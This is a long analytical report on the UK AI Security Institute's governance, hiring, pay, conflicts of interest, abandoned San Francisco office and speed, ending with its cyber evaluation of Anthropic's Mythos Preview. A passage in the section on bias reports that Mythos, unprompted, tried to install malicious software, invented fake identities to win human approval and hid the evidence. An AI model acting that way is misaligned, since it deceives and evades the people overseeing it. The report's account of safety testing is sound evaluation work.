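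Leung's second job also made the institute more attractive to applicants. The advert for research directors gave both her titles and promised influence over governments' decisions about AI. The careers page listed working with the prime minister's AI adviser as a benefit, and still did so on 23 November 2026, nearly two months after Leung gave up the role.

It is much harder to show that the arrangement changed any particular decision. When Leung stepped down, Narayan credited her with an AI agreement between Britain and Ukraine and with establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government encourages the building of data centres. Both were her work as adviser rather than the institute's. The institute's £120 million increase came in October, after she had left both full-time posts, though she may have argued for it earlier. The best evidence of the institute's influence on a prime minister,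 Burnham's use of its letter in November, also came after she left. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that influence she had built up and how much came from the move to the Cabinet Office or the events of that autumn.

One drawback was that she had less time for the institute, which Transformer noted was "no longer her sole focus". The timing was bad. Within a few weeks, Ilott was promoted, Beaumont arrived as the new director, and a government reshuffle replaced both the technology secretary and the minister responsible for the institute. Testing continued, and the institute later credited Beaumont with guiding it through rapid growth, so the damage can't have been severe. But a growing organisation would normally want its most senior technical manager to work there full time.

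The roles also conflicted. Starmer's government said Leung's appointment would support the prime minister in "unlocking the benefits" of AI, with economic growth as one of the aims. The institute did not do that kind of work, but Leung now held both roles. A company whose model had done badly in a test could end up discussing a data centre with the same person, and someone at the company would probably notice.

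Supporters of the arrangement could answer that someone has to weigh the benefits of AI against the risks, and that the prime minister was better off hearing about both from a person who understood the tests. I think that is right about advice to the prime minister, but the institute still needs companies and the public to believe that its findings have nothing to do with investment. There is no public evidence that Leung softened or delayed a finding, but outsiders would have had no way of knowing if she had.

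Leung's position must also have been awkward inside the institute. As chief technology officer she worked alongside Beaumont, the director responsible for the organisation, but as adviser she reported to people far above him. If they had disagreed about the institute's priorities, she could have gone straight to the prime minister, while he would have gone to his director general. They may have got on well and never had this problem, but it is a poor way to design an organisation. The plan for equal co-leaders, advertised in June 2026, may have been partly an attempt to make the balance between the official and the scientist more explicit.

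The arrangement was also fragile because it depended so heavily on one person. When Leung stepped back for personal reasons in September 2026, the institute lost both its chief technology officer and its most direct link to Downing Street. The Cabinet Office promised to appoint a new AI adviser "in due course".

Her new posts keep part of the overlap, because she became security adviser to the 2026 AI Taskforce when she became the institute's vice-chair. This was the first link the government had announced between the two bodies since putting both in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet in July. The combination is safer than the old one because she no longer runs the testing and her taskforce job is to advise on security, so she should be bringing the institute's concerns to the people promoting AI and not the other way round. She has also taken a part-time fellowship at Stanford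 University's Hoover Institution, and the Cabinet Office did not say how much time she would give to the taskforce and the institute.

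## How does it hire people from AI companies and universities?

The institute's senior scientists and many of its other researchers came from AI companies or leading universities. AI companies can pay them far more than a ministry can, and don't have to fit them into a civil service grade. To compete, the institute obtained legal exceptions to the recruitment rules and added large allowances to civil service salaries.

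### The normal rule

Civil servants have been supposed to win their posts on merit since the Northcote-Trevelyan report of 1854, and the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 made this law. Stuart (2024), the First Civil Service Commissioner, reminded the heads of ministries that section 10 requires recruitment "on merit on the basis of fair and open competition". Normally a ministry advertises a post at a fixed grade, judges everyone against the criteria in the advert and appoints the best candidate. The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, audits recruitment, and one of its commissioners chairs the competition for each of the most senior jobs.

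Section 12 lets the Commission make exceptions when the needs of the civil service justify them. It recognises ten kinds, and four could apply to the institute's researchers:

- temporary appointments
- secondments, in which people work for the government for a while but keep their own employer
- appointments for highly specialist skills
- the conversion of a temporary appointment into a permanent one, after a fair assessment on merit

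Ministries can approve most exceptions themselves. They need the Commission's consent to appoint someone for more than two years, to make a second exception for the same person within 12 months, or to pay a salary that reaches the minimum for a director (Pay Band 2), whatever the person's rank. That minimum was £97,000 when the Commission's interim chief executive explained the system (Owen, in *Exceptions to recruitment on merit*). A research engineer may manage nobody and still earn more than that, so the institute would have needed a separate business case for each of its better-paid recruits.

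The Civil Service Commission rarely refuses requests to hire under an exception. In its annual report for 2024 to 2025, it counted 461 requests, of which it rejected eight and approved 32 only in part. Almost half of all requests were for secondments, and only five used the exception for highly specialist skills. That exception seems suited to hiring AI researchers, but the institute has relied on temporary appointments instead.

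### Permission in advance

The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the institute avoided making a case for every recruit. In 2024 the institute told the Commission that the people it wanted were used to starting a job about a week after applying. That can't be true of every AI company, but it shows how fast the institute thought its competitors hired. In its business case, DSIT argued that the team had an urgent goal and needed skills that the rest of government lacked.

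The Commission and DSIT tried out a "class approval", in which the Commission gave DSIT a set number of exceptions for a defined type of role before DSIT knew whom it would appoint. In return, the institute had to put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on whom it had hired. The Commission was satisfied with the first small group, raised DSIT's allowance and has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

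The article did not give the number of people hired this way, but the regulator had published a partial count a few months earlier. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) named 15 institute staff in its return for April to September 2025, all on temporary appointments of 24 months. They included the heads of testing and alignment and several research engineers, but also software engineers and a chief information security officer, so the institute was not using the exception only for rare AI scientists. The list covered 33 people across government, and the other 18 were all secondees.

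The true number is higher, because the list left out anyone paid below the Pay Band 2 minimum and anyone whose name the government keeps secret. DSIT had already acknowledged in its *Response* to questions about its use of exceptions since the July 2024 election that many of its recent cases were technical staff for the institute.

In April 2024 the AI Safety Institute publicly advertised a post of 12 to 24 months, labelled "Temporary (not fair and open)", and invited applications from people on loan or secondment. People without contacts at the institute could therefore apply, though the ministry was hiring by exception and did not have to run the full competition. The Commission's chief executive, who had helped to run the pilot, said it had not lowered standards. The published evidence consists mostly of the two partners' praise for each other. The Commission's audit that year rated recruitment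 across the whole of DSIT as "fair", the middle of the three ratings it gave. The AI Security Institute went back to fair and open competition to recruit its director in 2026.

The institute can also recruit abroad more easily than most of Whitehall. According to its *Careers* page, it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas, while applicants for other posts must meet the usual civil service nationality rules. Security vetting is a bigger obstacle. The two lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years' recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. A researcher from California may be able to start testing models straight away but have to wait for access to secret intelligence, which was one of the main reasons for putting the work in government.

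Two-year appointments also make the institute's workforce less stable. The first appointments on the 2025 list end in spring 2027. Extending them at these salaries requires the Commission's consent, and making them permanent requires a new assessment on merit. Meanwhile, these staff have good reason to think about where to work next, and the companies whose models they test are obvious candidates.

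### What a researcher earns

In September 2026 the institute was recruiting for the team that tries to get past AI models' safeguards. Its advert, *Misuse Red Team*, described a selection process of up to six stages, from an initial assessment to a final interview with senior leaders. It listed five pay levels, from £65,000 to £145,000. A researcher at Level 5, the middle level, would earn between £105,000 and £115,000.

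Only £61,620 of that is base salary. The rest is a "technical allowance" of £43,380 to £53,380, which researchers receive as ordinary pay. The base is close to the pay of an ordinary Grade 7 official, a middle manager two grades below the senior civil service. For comparison, the AI Security Institute's *Strategy Lead* advert offered £54,415 for a non-technical post that called for a deep understanding of Whitehall.

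| | Researcher, Level 5 | Strategy lead | Director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base salary | £61,620 | £54,415 | £100,000 to £162,500 |
| Technical allowance | £43,380 to £53,380 | None | None |
| Total pay | £105,000 to £115,000 | £54,415 | £100,000 to £162,500 |
| Employer's pension contribution | About £17,850 | £15,764 | £28,970 or more |

The researcher earns about twice as much as the strategy lead, and more than the lowest salary offered to the director. The institute also keeps these posts outside the special pay framework government uses for its other digital and technology specialists.

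The allowance costs the ministry less than a higher salary would, because the ministry pays its 28.97% pension contribution only on base salary. On a full £105,000 package, that contribution would be more than £30,000.

Total pay at this level has not risen since at least April 2024, when the institute was already offering £105,000 to £135,000 for Levels 5 and 6. Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, an undated advert, lists a base salary of £55,805 for Level 5. The base has since risen by £5,815, and the allowance has fallen by the same amount. Researchers' pensions have improved, but their pay has not kept up with prices.

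AI companies pay far more than the institute. Satariano and Mozur reported in the New York Times in May 2026 that many of the institute's staff had given up pay worth millions of dollars at these companies. The institute's pay ceiling was £145,000 (about $195,000), so someone who left a $1 million package to join at the top of the scale took a cut of roughly 80%. These are probably the most extreme cases, and packages that size usually include shares, which can lose value. A new graduate would give up much less. Still, in 2026 the government advertised the chief research officer's post at well above the normal scale, which suggests that it no longer expected that scale to attract a scientist of such standing.

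### What it offers in place of money

The institute's adverts and careers page put the work itself ahead of the benefits. The main attractions are:

- access to several frontier models before their release, and plenty of computing power
- freedom to pursue uncertain research ideas without having to turn them into a product
- opportunities to publish and to work with outside researchers
- direct influence on governments and AI companies
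- five days a year for learning, with a stipend, and money for conferences
- at least 25 days' leave, 36 weeks of shared paid parental leave plus three extra weeks, and the civil service pension
- hybrid working, with offices available in six other British cities as well as London

The institute's best argument to recruits is that it offers both academic freedom and the chance to test models before their release. Universities rarely get such access, and companies have products to sell. The argument evidently persuades some people who have other choices. The head of the institute's red team, a 25-year-old American, chose it over a technology job in San Francisco after graduating from Harvard.

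A sense of mission also has drawbacks. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several of the institute's staff had gone on sick leave because of stress, according to Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, a Russian summary of the story. The Financial Times blamed a punishing schedule of tests on unreleased models and fear of what they might soon be able to do. A former employee told the paper that believing you are working on the world's most important problem can lead to a toxic culture. People who accepted low pay for the sake of the work may leave quickly if it becomes unbearable.

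### Shares and interests

A tester who used to work for an AI company may still own shares in it or hope to go back. Friendships also make it harder to write a damning report about former colleagues. Even an honest researcher might give a former employer the benefit of the doubt when a result is ambiguous.

The government publishes the interests of only a few of the people concerned. The registers that DSIT (2024) set up cover members of its boards and committees, and people whom a minister has appointed directly to a post that no law created, such as the chair, Ian Hogarth. The public can therefore look up his investments. Researchers who test models disclose their interests only to the ministry, which Owen explained is responsible for background checks and questions of propriety when it appoints someone by exception.

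Hogarth's case shows how strict the rules can be. According to the DSIT document *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, four of his investments fell directly within the taskforce's work: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold his shares in the first three, and also in Faculty, a British AI firm that DSIT had not considered a conflict. DSIT set the sale price at the shares' value in June 2023, when he became chair, so that he would not profit from later events. He arranged to receive no personal gain from his Stability AI shares.

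This probably cost him a great deal of money. Satariano and Mozur put Anthropic's value at about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and reported that it might soon reach $900 billion. Even allowing for the new shares the company has sold since, his stake would have been worth many times what he got for it.

He also agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies he had invested in, and not to share confidential information with his outside interests. But he remained a partner at Plural, a venture capital firm, while chairing the institute. He promised to take no part in Plural's decisions about companies within the institute's scope, though the agreement made an allowance for funds in which he was only a small, passive investor.

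The weakness was the delay in publishing details. The government announced in June 2023 that Hogarth would sell his holdings, but DSIT first gave details on 18 October 2024, 16 months after his appointment. For most of that time, people outside the ministry had to rely on its assurance that the conflict of interest was under control.

Matt Clifford's interests took longer to come out because DSIT refused to publish the full list while he was Starmer's adviser. Campaigners eventually got it through a freedom of information request. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* counted interests in nearly 500 technology firms, 449 of them through Entrepreneur First, the investment company he co-founded. Those disclosures concerned his advisory post in Downing Street, but ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2025) also still listed him as vice-chair of the institute's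 external advisory board in July 2025.

### Going back to the companies

Civil servants must follow the Business Appointment Rules, which can require them to get approval for new jobs for up to two years after they leave. The Civil Service Commission's *Advisory Board Member, UKAI Trade Organisation Limited* explains that the rules exist to protect the integrity of the government. The Commission was advising a former official at Pay Band 3, the level of a director general. Ministries decide most cases below that level themselves, and can delay the move or restrict what the person does in the new job.

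Two DSIT officials went to Anthropic in 2025 under different conditions. The deputy director for international AI policy left at the end of February and started at Anthropic on 18 March. DSIT barred her from dealing with the government for three months after she left, and from lobbying for Anthropic's particular benefit for a year, but explicitly allowed her to work on the company's new cooperation agreement with the government. The head of AI engineering left on 1 December and started at Anthropic the next day. DSIT required him to keep privileged information confidential, but set no waiting period and did not specifically restrict lobbying.

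Neither job title suggests that the person worked at the institute. DSIT's published cases for 2025 and its list for January to March 2026 (DSIT, 2026) do not identify anyone as having left the institute. This is limited reassurance because the data covers only senior civil servants and people of equivalent level, so a junior researcher could leave for OpenAI without appearing in it.

The best-known moves were by people who helped to create the institute. Sunak became a paid senior adviser to Anthropic in 2025, after the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which advises on former ministers' jobs, had considered the risks (*Advice Letter*). Clifford followed in 2026 while he was still chair of the research agency ARIA. Chi Onwurah wrote to Narayan that Clifford's new position was a global lobbying role and that his plan to keep both jobs was "a clear conflict of interest" (House of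 Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Three days later Clifford resigned from ARIA (Times Higher Education, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026). According to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, nobody had accused him of anything improper, and both organisations said they had kept his two roles separate.

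Secondments would create a sharper conflict of interest, since secondees stay on their employer's payroll. DSIT has accepted them from organisations with an interest in AI policy. Shone (2026) reported in *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* that the Tony Blair Institute hired a senior official who ran the government's AI programme, then lent the official back to the same job. Shone saw this as a possible loophole in the rules on officials' later employment. The case did not involve the AI Security Institute, and none of its 15 staff on the Commission's list was a secondee. But its careers page still mentions secondments and consulting contracts, and it would be very hard to justify taking a secondee from a company whose models it tests.

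### Does the closeness bias the work?

Besides the staff's CVs, critics can point to the institute's work with AI companies. On its *About* page, the AI Security Institute says its collaborations give it "privileged access" to how companies develop their models and let it support their decisions about safety. A team that helps a company in this way and needs its permission to test the next model has reasons to be tactful. Satariano and Mozur reported that the institute keeps much of its research secret, sharing it only with certain government agencies and companies, and that its researchers are not told how the most advanced models are trained and built. If so, the institute's access is less privileged than it claims, and it may be staying discreet to keep it.

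The usual defence of hiring from AI companies is that nobody else could do the job. Owen wrote that the civil service "simply struggles to recruit" in AI. Testers who have never built a large model would probably miss faults that a former OpenAI engineer would look for first. Financial regulators have the same problem with bankers. The institute could hire more from universities, as it did with two of its first research directors, but academics in this field often have company links too.

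That is a good argument for hiring these people but not for keeping their interests private. In June 2026 the institute wanted a director who could secure companies' cooperation "while maintaining independence and public trust", and the AI Security Institute asked for similar independence in its chief research officer. These requirements applied to two leaders, and outsiders would learn more from rules that also covered the testers.

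The institute's results are mildly encouraging, since it has found faults in every leading model it has tested. Anthropic has the most visible ties to people around the institute, yet some of the harshest published findings concern its Mythos model. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* describes a test in which the model tried without specific instructions to install malicious software, invented fake identities to get people to approve its actions and then disguised the evidence. The researchers stopped the test after about an hour. A team that wanted to protect Anthropic would be unlikely to publicise this.

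This evidence has limits. A company may mind a report that its model is alarmingly good at hacking less than a report that its safeguards are careless, because customers also learn from the first that the model is very capable. None of the critics cited here has identified a result that the institute softened, but outsiders see only what it publishes, so a softened result would be hard to spot.

Staff could also be biased towards seeing danger. People who give up most of their pay to work on the dangers of AI are likely to have believed in those dangers before they arrived. They may be quicker than others to see deception in a model's odd behaviour, and selling their shares would not change that. The best check on both kinds of bias is for other researchers to repeat the tests. The institute makes this easier by giving away Inspect, its testing software, but outsiders can't repeat tests on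 unreleased models or check secret findings.

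## Why did it open an office in San Francisco?

In May 2024 the institute said it would open an office in San Francisco, so that it could recruit in the AI companies' home city as well as persuade people to move to London. It is unclear whether the office ever opened, and evidence from the next two and a half years suggests that the institute kept working from Britain.

### The plan

Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, announced the office on 20 May 2024, the day before an AI summit in Seoul that Britain co-hosted with South Korea. Government Technology's *UK AI Safety Institute to expand to San Francisco* described it as the institute's first overseas office. The AI Security Institute's *Announcing our San Francisco office* gave three reasons: hiring more talented people, working closely with the American AI Safety Institute, and getting to know the wider AI research community. Ministers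 put more weight on the companies. According to a government statement in NBC Boston's *Britain expands AI Safety Institute to San Francisco amid scrutiny* (2024), they wanted to engage with the largest AI labs, "headquartered in both London and San Francisco".

Hiring was probably the most urgent of these reasons. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute had 23 technical researchers and wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year. By May it had just over 30, and AI companies were offering the same people far more money. Some of those people would never consider moving to London.

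The wish to work with the American government is a weaker explanation. The two governments had already signed an agreement in April, and the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* promised that they would share information and exchange expert staff under it. The American institute was also part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has its headquarters in Maryland. Some of the institute's staff may have worked in California, but a British team that mainly wanted to be near American officials would have gone to Washington.

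Donelan also had a political reason to announce something, because critics were attacking Britain for having no AI law while the European Union was about to adopt one. She called the new office "British leadership in AI in action". On the same day, the institute published its first public test results and announced a partnership with Canada.

The government planned to open the office that summer with a team of technical staff under a research director. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* pointed out that the government had not given the team's size or listed the jobs. Ian Hogarth wrote in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that jobs in London were already open and that readers would "soon be able to work for the UK AI Safety Institute in Silicon Valley". He also named the institute's three research directors but did not link any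 of them to the new office.

### Did it open?

Two days after the announcement, Rishi Sunak called a general election, which he lost on 4 July. The campaign and the arrival of new ministers took up the summer in which the office was due to open. In August, Keir Starmer's government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had promised. This shows that Labour was willing to drop its predecessors' plans for AI, but not that it dropped the San Francisco office.

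A freedom of information reply may be a sign that the institute had no team in San Francisco by late September 2024. The institute was planning a two-day event there that November for companies that had made safety commitments at the Seoul summit. Asked about the cost, DSIT replied on 27 September that it meant to keep the number of institute staff attending low and had not yet settled a budget for them. Staff already based in the city could have attended at very little cost. But the request wasn't about the office, and officials may have been thinking only of people flying from London.

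A stronger clue is in *Our First Year*, a review published on 13 November 2024 by Ilott and Leung, the institute's director and chief technology officer. It covered the tests of 16 models, the joint work with the Americans, the coming conference and the first meeting of an international network of similar institutes the following week. That meeting was also in San Francisco, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), but the review did not mention an office there. It ended with an appeal for recruits, and an American office would have been an obvious thing to advertise.

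The AI Security Institute keeps a list of posts about its own organisation, and between May 2024 and February 2026 it added none about the San Francisco office after the original announcement. In June 2026 the institute described its staff, budget and relations with AI companies on its "about" page without mentioning San Francisco. Its adverts for technical staff that year placed the jobs in London, including the *Research Engineer* post in June, the *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* post in July and the red team job in September.

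None of this proves that the office never existed. A small team could have hired people through personal contacts or separate American adverts, or the office could have opened quietly and closed again. The institute might also have placed one or two people in the British consulate without considering them an office. But the government had announced the plan with a ministerial statement and a launch date, and organisations usually tell people when they carry out such plans. The institute most likely postponed the office during the change of government and then let the idea drop.

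If the San Francisco office did open, its opening date, leader, number of staff and work are unknown, as is whether it was still open in late 2026. The Cabinet Office, which took over the institute from DSIT, could settle the matter by answering a freedom of information request or a parliamentary question, since it would know whether it is paying for premises or staff in California.

### How a British ministry works abroad

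The government did not publish the terms on which the office would operate, but the general rules for British officials abroad give a fair idea of the choices it faced.

The first practical problem would have been the premises. If the institute had rented an office, the technology secretary would legally have been the tenant. It would have been easier to borrow space from the Foreign Office, which runs Britain's embassies and consulates and charges other ministries for using them. DSIT already did this in San Francisco, where the consulate housed some of the science officers in a network it ran jointly with the Foreign Office. Since 2020 Britain had also had a technology envoy in the city, a post first held by the consul general. Whether the institute rented or borrowed space, the British ambassador in Washington would have had overall authority over its staff there, as he does over other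 British officials in the United States. So the researchers might have had one boss in London for their science and another in Washington for anything that affected relations with the Americans.

The rules on staff would have depended on where each person came from:

- Civil servants sent from London would normally keep their British contracts and receive allowances for living abroad. They would need American visas for foreign officials.
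- American citizens would need no visa. British missions usually hire local people on local contracts, with local pay and employment rules. An American who works for a foreign government in the United States also has to pay social security tax as if self-employed, which makes a modest salary look worse.
- Researchers from other countries, of whom there are many in San Francisco's AI companies, often have visas tied to their employer. They would need new permission to work for the British government.

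Recruiting in California would have had a large advantage, because the institute could have hired local researchers without the special permission it needed for many of its London staff. The legal requirement for open competition does not apply when officials choose someone abroad for work done wholly abroad.

It could also have set a different pay scale, and it would have needed one, because even the top of its normal London scale is low for an experienced AI engineer in a city with some of the highest rents in America. The institute would probably have spent more per person in San Francisco than in London and still paid far less than nearby AI companies.

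Security rules would have limited what the team could do. Few newly hired Californians would have met the residence rules for British security clearance, and highly classified work requires specially protected rooms. The team could have tried to break a chatbot's safeguards or studied alignment, but probably could not have run tests based on British intelligence about weapons or cyberattacks.

### Would it have been worth the money?

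The strongest argument for the office is that it helps the institute recruit and keep staff. Geoffrey Irving, the former chief scientist, might have stayed on the staff if he could have done the job from California. Some researchers would presumably have joined if they could have worked there, though the institute can't count the people who never applied because the job was in London.

The institute has still grown without a Californian team. Its technical staff roughly tripled between the announcement and June 2026, and the American who leads its red team turned down San Francisco for London. The chance to work in Parliament Square may even help attract mission-driven Americans, and a branch office near OpenAI would have been less distinctive. I think the institute lost something by not having a team in California, but less than ministers would have expected in 2024.

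Access to models is a weaker reason for the office, because companies can let testers use them over the internet. In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States to test Anthropic's Mythos, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, as The Indian Express reported. It also tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI jointly with the Americans in late 2024, around the time the new office should have been getting established.

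An office would have helped more with informal contact. San Francisco is eight hours behind London for most of the year, so a company's working day there begins as the institute's London staff are going home. Staff based in San Francisco could ask a question at lunch, or hear that a release date had moved before anyone sent an email about it. This is useful to testers, who often get only a short time with a model before its release.

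The San Francisco office would not have helped much when the American government itself blocked access to a model, as it reportedly did in September 2026. Anthropic told the institute at the time that no organisation outside the United States had its Mythos 5.1 model. Although a British team in San Francisco would have been inside the country, it would still have worked for a foreign government.

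OpenAI and Anthropic have also both expanded in London, according to Mediafax's *Silicon Valley are un nou rival*, a Romanian summary of a July 2026 report in Nature. Google DeepMind has always had its headquarters there. The institute's staff can now have much of the contact that ministers wanted in 2024 without leaving London, though the companies still make most of their top-level decisions in California.

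The testers might also have grown too close to the people they were testing. The institute's London staff already have ties to the companies, but San Francisco's AI researchers often share friends and housemates as well as former employers. A team far from its managers would have found social pressure harder to resist, especially if part of its job was to maintain good relations with the companies.

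Three days before the announcement, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies AI and society, criticised the AI Security Institute's whole approach. It argued that companies could refuse access when they liked, citing a Politico report that three of the four main developers had not provided the early access they had agreed to. Evaluators also told the Ada Lovelace Institute that current tests served companies' interests better than those of the public or regulators. It called for a law giving the government the power to approve models before release. Opening an office in San Francisco was a very different response to the same problem. It might have made companies more willing to cooperate, but it would have done nothing about a company that still refused, and it could have made the tests look even more like a service to the industry.

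Lending staff was a cheaper way to get some of the benefits. In September 2025, Britain and the United States renewed their promise to exchange staff between the two institutes, as Transformer reported. Britain doesn't need to lease an office for a researcher on loan to the American institute. The researcher would also get to know the officials whose approval matters when the US government takes an interest in who tests American models.

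### Other governments in Silicon Valley

The European Union opened an office in San Francisco in September 2022, sharing premises with the Irish consulate. Its first head, Gerard de Graaf, was a European Commission official who had worked on the EU's new laws for online platforms. He reported to the EU's delegation in Washington and worked as a diplomat, explaining European rules to tech companies and telling Brussels what they were doing. The office did not test models, which is the job of the Commission's AI Office in Brussels. The AI Office can legally demand information from the developers of large models and evaluate the models itself.

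The EU therefore has one set of people who get to know the companies and another who judge their products. The institute's plan would have given both tasks to the same small team. Britain could copy the EU's arrangement at little cost, because it already has diplomats in San Francisco who could pass on news and arrange meetings while the testers stayed in London. But the EU's approach works partly because its testers have legal powers and so can be less friendly.

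Even earlier, in 2017, Denmark sent Casper Klynge to Silicon Valley as the world's first "tech ambassador" because it thought the largest technology companies now mattered to a small country as much as many foreign states did. He got to know the companies well, and in 2020 he left to run Microsoft's relations with European governments. Diplomats move to companies fairly often, and Denmark lost a good negotiator. If a government tester moved to an AI company, the company would also gain someone who knew how the government's tests worked and where they were weakest.

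## Has the design made the institute faster?

The government meant to open the San Francisco office within months and probably never did, although the institute advertises its ability to "move fast". The rest of its record is better. Enough dates are public to roughly measure how long it took to set up the institute, hire people, get computing power and contracts, and report on a model.

### Thirteen months to a published test

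Ministers announced the taskforce's £100 million on 24 April 2023, about six weeks after they first mentioned the taskforce in a review of foreign and defence policy. The periods in the table start from the funding announcement.

| Milestone | Date | Months after funding |
|---|---|---|
| Government names Ian Hogarth as chair | 18 June 2023 | 1.8 |
| Taskforce reports that it has a research team | 7 September 2023 | 4.5 |
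| Government launches the institute | 2 November 2023 | 6.3 |
| Institute reports 23 technical researchers and its first tests of unreleased models | 5 February 2024 | 9.4 |
| Institute publishes its first model tests | 20 May 2024 | 12.9 |

In his progress report of 5 February, *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) wrote that he began hiring in July 2023. The first researchers therefore arrived between two and four and a half months after the funding.

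The taskforce counted its age from late June, around the time Hogarth arrived, since it called itself 18 weeks old on 30 October. By that count, it had a research team after 11 weeks and became an institute after 18. But it had already spent two months with money and no chair, and any government that copies the model will also have to find a chair. The UK's search finished sooner than planned, since in April the government had expected to name the chair "later in the summer".

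The Bletchley summit probably explains much of the early pace. The team's combined research experience tripled in the seven weeks before the summit but rose only from 150 to 168 years in the three months after it. Some early arrivals also did not stay long. In October the taskforce announced that Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on the social effects of AI, was joining. By February she and the institute had agreed to find other ways of working together, partly so that she could focus on her other projects. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic who helped plan the first research, returned to his university work after six months, though his role had always centred on the summit.

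The institute was slower to publish than to hire. It was testing unreleased models by February 2024, but the first results it published, in May, were for models that were already public. Those tests took place in April, and the results came out three to seven weeks later. The institute found that even basic tricks could get past the models' safeguards. It had also tested a frontier model before release, but Hogarth said only that he would share more about such work "in due course".

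### How quickly does it hire?

The institute told the Civil Service Commission that a one-week turnaround is normal for AI researchers, but its own hiring is unlikely to be that fast. According to its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, applicants for technical jobs send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills assessments and then have two to four interviews. The Commission praised the institute's hiring pilot but did not report how long a typical appointment took.

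The growth of the team provides a rough substitute. DSIT had one frontier AI researcher in mid-June 2023 and the institute had 23 by 5 February 2024, a net gain of about one every 10 or 11 days. The team then grew by roughly one every 13 days until May 2024, when it had just over 30. After that it grew by about one every 11 days, to more than 100 technical staff by June 2026. These rates are rough because the institute rounds its totals, may have changed whom it counts as technical, and does not report leavers separately.

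The Commission began approving exceptions in advance in 2024, but the team did not grow noticeably faster afterwards than it had in 2023. The arrangement may have mainly helped the institute replace people who left, or kept hiring from slowing as AI companies raised their offers.

Ordinary Whitehall recruitment is a useful but imperfect comparison. The National Audit Office's *Civil service workforce* (2023) put the average time from publishing an advert to completing basic checks at 100 days. Georgia Gould, a Cabinet Office minister, later told Parliament that the median for recruitment ending between April and June 2024 ranged from 25 to 69 days across 17 departments for posts below the senior civil service, according to Parallel Parliament's *Civil Servants* (2024). The two sets of figures may not measure the same thing, so they don't prove that Whitehall got faster, but they suggest that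 the quickest departments can fill an ordinary post in under a month. The institute's harder problem is getting the right person to apply, which depends more on pay and mission than on hiring speed.

Individual cases can mislead. Geoffrey Irving spent the four months between accepting his job and starting it travelling with his family, walking around London and working on a mathematical project, as he explained in *Reflections on AISI*. The gap was not a bureaucratic delay, though it could be mistaken for one.

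The institute was slowest in filling its top job, which had no permanent holder for a year after Oliver Ilott's promotion. It did not advertise the post until June 2026, so most of the delay came before the competition began. Testing continued in the meantime.

### Computers, contracts and promises

None of the four progress reports from 2023 and 2024 gives the time between ordering computing power and using it. The taskforce got started with help from the prime minister's data science team. Isambard-AI, the Bristol supercomputer meant for its larger experiments, had not been built by the end of October 2023. A new organisation without a ministry behind it would have had to rent computers or persuade someone to lend them.

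The number of partnerships is the closest thing to a measure of contracting speed. The taskforce had 11 partner organisations after 18 weeks, and the institute had more than 20 by February 2024, including Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm, and RAND, an American research organisation. At least one partnership was not a purchase, since the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project came on secondment. But the taskforce was under normal Treasury controls at the time, so those controls evidently did not stop it from starting small projects quickly. The partnership counts don't measure how quickly it could make large purchases.

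Getting access to the models took longer. AI companies promised early access in June 2023. The Frontier AI Taskforce was still working with them to secure it on 30 October, and the institute reported in February 2024 that testing had begun. A different legal form would not have shortened this wait much, because the companies controlled the models and no law required them to grant access sooner.

### Six days in April

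Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public because it feared that the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The institute published its findings on the model six days later, with a weekend in between, according to the New York Times report in The Indian Express.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* includes "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Before April 2025, no model could complete the institute's expert-level challenges. Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time.

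Those challenges test separate skills, but a real attacker has to combine many of them. The institute had therefore built "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks for practising attacks. One, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. The institute estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete it.

The testers gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at the attack. In each, it could read and write up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). It finished the attack three times, which no model had done before, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16.

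Mythos Preview failed on the other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on the computers that control industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office-network part, so the testers learned little about whether it could attack the industrial part.

The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against good defences. The testers had told the model to attack and had given it access to the network. Nobody was defending the simulated systems, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm in a real company. Its performance was still improving at the token limit, so an attacker with more money might do better. The institute advised organisations to install security updates, control who has access to their systems and keep proper logs.

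Security experts widely cited the findings. Before the end of the month, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, told journalists that other countries wanted to learn from the institute's work (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

But the six days are counted from Anthropic's announcement, not from when the institute received the model. The institute had tested early versions of Mythos Preview before its release, in separate research on whether models sabotage safety work, so at least some staff had access to a version of the model before 7 April. The institute did not publish when its cyber testers got access.

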